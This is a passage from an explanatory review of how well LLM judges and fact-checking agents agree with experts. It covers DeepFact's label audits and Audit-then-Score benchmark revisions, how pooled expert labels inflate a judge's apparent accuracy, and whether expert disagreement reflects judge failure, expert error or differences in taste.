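| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The published shares imply that, in the first audit, the agent was right about 40 of the 56 claims that the specialists had got wrong, and the specialists accepted 32 of those corrections. On the other 16, the agent was also wrong, and no specialist found the right answer. The agent was wrong about 23 claims that the specialists had got right, and it misled them on four of these.

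Seeing the agent's evidence thus helped far more often than it hurt. But the agent was right on about 73% of the claims, and a less accurate one could do more harm. Also, no group rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from checking a second time.

The case for blind grading still holds despite these results. Showing people a verdict and its evidence can improve labels, but how often they approve the verdict is still a poor measure of the judge's accuracy. *DeepFact* could distinguish good corrections from bad ones only because it had known answers to check them against.

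### Labels that can change

*DeepFact* turns this audit into a way of maintaining a benchmark, called Audit-then-Score:

1. The benchmark stores a label and the reasons for it with each claim.
2. A new verifier checks the claims. When it disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or a trusted agent, compares the two cases and accepts the change if the new one is stronger.
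4. The accepted changes form a new version of the benchmark, and the verifier gets its score against that version.

A correct verifier therefore doesn't lose points for a mistake an expert made months earlier. Suppose an expert marked the asthma report's 12% figure as supported but overlooked that it applied only to children under five. A verifier that detected this could submit the passage and have the label changed.

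Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work, 65.5% of it in the first round. The number of test claims needing expert attention fell from 621 in that round to 361, 247 and 182 in the audits. In a simulation, final accuracy was 76.2% when a random quarter of the disagreements were audited in each round and 89.5% when three-quarters were.

Revising labels doesn't remove errors that the verifiers share, because an audit starts only when a verifier disagrees with a label. The labels can also drift towards the verdicts those verifiers tend to give. *DeepFact* plans for experts to recheck the benchmark once changes affect more than 5% of its verdicts. Scores also need a benchmark version number, since the same verifier could get a different score after a revision.

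The agent in the last two audits, DeepFact-Eval, is itself a verifier. After reading the whole report, it runs several searches, summarizes the pages they return and queries each page in detail to find what the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval was right on 83.4% of the benchmark's claims, compared with 58.5% for the best older fact-checking method and 69.1% for the best general research agent. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%. These comparisons somewhat favour DeepFact-Eval because its own challenges helped to set the benchmark's labels. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

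DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact, the set of scientific claims that Goo and colleagues also used, rose from 84.6% to an estimated 94.7% after the researchers reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels. Some of those labels were probably wrong or ambiguous. But reviewing only disagreements can't lower a verifier's score, because it misses cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong.

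### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Researchers often combine several experts' grades into one label, such as the majority verdict or the median score, and measure how often the judge agrees with it. Comparing that rate with how often individual experts agree with each other gives the judge an unfair advantage.

Suppose each expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no criteria and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

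$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The majority of three experts is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on

$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.74$$

of criteria. The judge appears to beat the experts by six points, though it is exactly as accurate as each of them. A fair baseline compares a fourth expert with the majority of the other three, which also gives 74%.

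*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in real data from software engineering. Six people had rated how well commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) explained the reason for a change. On the 200 messages where the ratings differed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement rose to 0.57. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

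Testing a judge on cases chosen because experts disagree also exaggerates how well it does against those experts. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. But when a human rater took the judge's place, and the other raters' disagreement determined which summaries counted as disputed, that person also beat the baseline, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Selecting for disagreement makes the raters used in the selection look inconsistent, so any rater left out of it seems better by comparison.

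The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges, and they scored below the fair human baseline in nearly all comparisons over the full benchmarks. For the adequacy of Java summaries, the human baseline was 0.84 and the three judges scored 0.49 to 0.59. Their prompts were ones that had worked best for older models, so better prompts might narrow the gap. Short software texts also differ from research reports, but pooling can distort a comparison on any material.

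*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, December 2026) had 72 AI-written research ideas scored by three experts who didn't know which system had produced them. Averaged over six qualities, the correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between GPT-6 Astra and the experts. Weaker judges had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. The result supports using Astra for this task, but a lead of 0.02 on 72 ideas doesn't show that it is better than an expert, especially if the researchers compared it with the experts' average scores.

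The exception was soundness, meaning whether an idea's central argument holds. The experts agreed with each other less on soundness than on any other quality, and Astra agreed with them even less. When the researchers expanded the same ideas into longer plans, one workflow's average soundness score from two judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while its importance scores fell slightly. The judges' soundness scores therefore depend partly on how much detail a proposal includes. Some of the increase may be fair, because details can fill gaps in an argument, but a developer would need to check that added detail alone doesn't raise a report's score for analytical depth.

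### A bad judge or a matter of taste?

Low agreement may mean that judges can't recognize quality, or that quality is partly a matter of taste, in which case no single set of verdicts could satisfy every expert. Hwang and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. One expert's overall preferences followed that person's own grades for relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and citation support, so the two could agree on every fact about a pair of reports and still prefer different ones.

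Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, provide evidence for both readings. They matched 105 researchers with topics they knew and had them compare pairs of literature reviews without knowing who or what had written them. The judge was Qwen3-235B, and the last column compares it with DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Quality | Experts with each other | Judge with experts | Two judges with each other |
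|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83.3% | 58.6% | 78.3% |
| Claim support | 55.6% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 63.9% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 62.0% | 73.9% |
| Overall usefulness | 86.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |

For overall usefulness, the judge ranked human-written reviews eighth out of ten sources, while the experts ranked them first. Differences in taste can't explain this disagreement, because the experts mostly agreed with each other. The two judges also agreed with each other, which suggests a shared bias, possibly towards fluent, well-formatted text.

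On claim support and research suggestions, the judge agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, so this test can't show that the judge did worse than an expert. Taste is a plausible reason for the experts' disagreements about research suggestions, since researchers differ on which questions are worth pursuing. It is a less plausible reason for their disagreements about claim support, because there is usually a right answer about whether a paper supports a claim. On those, the experts may have checked different citations or missed errors, as the specialists in *DeepFact* did.

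All five expert figures are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that they come from only a few dozen comparisons and are less precise than they look. If there were 36, the true rate behind the 86.1% could be as low as 71%, still well above the judge's 60.6%. The experts agreed more than Hwang and colleagues' experts did, probably because the reviews varied more, from human work to the output of weak models.

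A further test is whether the judge improves when it sees how experts decide. Zhao and colleagues gave judges examples of expert verdicts on similar reviews, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' ranking for overall usefulness:

| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
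| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Random examples raised Qwen's correlation only to 0.634, so the relevance of the examples mattered. The improvement suggests that the experts shared a standard that the judges could partly learn. But the examples seem to come from the same writers as the tested reviews, so a judge may have learned to recognize the style of writers the experts liked. A ranking of ten writers also gives little information about single reviews.

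Several kinds of evidence can help a developer decide between the two readings, as well as the possibility that the experts are wrong:

| Test | The judge is failing | The experts are making mistakes | Tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have several experts grade the same report blind. | They agree with each other but not with the judge. | They often disagree, even about facts. | They agree about facts but prefer different reports. |
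| Have each expert grade it again weeks later. | Their verdicts stay the same. | Their verdicts often change. | Each expert's verdict stays the same, but the experts still differ. |
| Include claims with known answers. | The judge gets them wrong. | The experts get them wrong. | Both get them right. |
| Show the experts the evidence behind the judge's verdict. | They find an error in it. | They find their own error. | They accept the evidence but weigh it differently. |

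No single row is decisive. For example, experts can repeat the same mistake weeks later, and a persuasive explanation can lead them to change a correct verdict.

If graders disagree about whether a cited page in the asthma report gives the 12% figure, the developer needs to check the page again. If they disagree about whether the report convincingly explains the conflicting studies, the developer needs to ask the experts for their reasons, because one of them may know of a study that contradicts the explanation. An epidemiologist and a city official may agree on all of this and still prefer different reports, in which case one overall score can't match both preferences. The developer can have the judge score each quality separately and let each reader decide how much weight to give each score.
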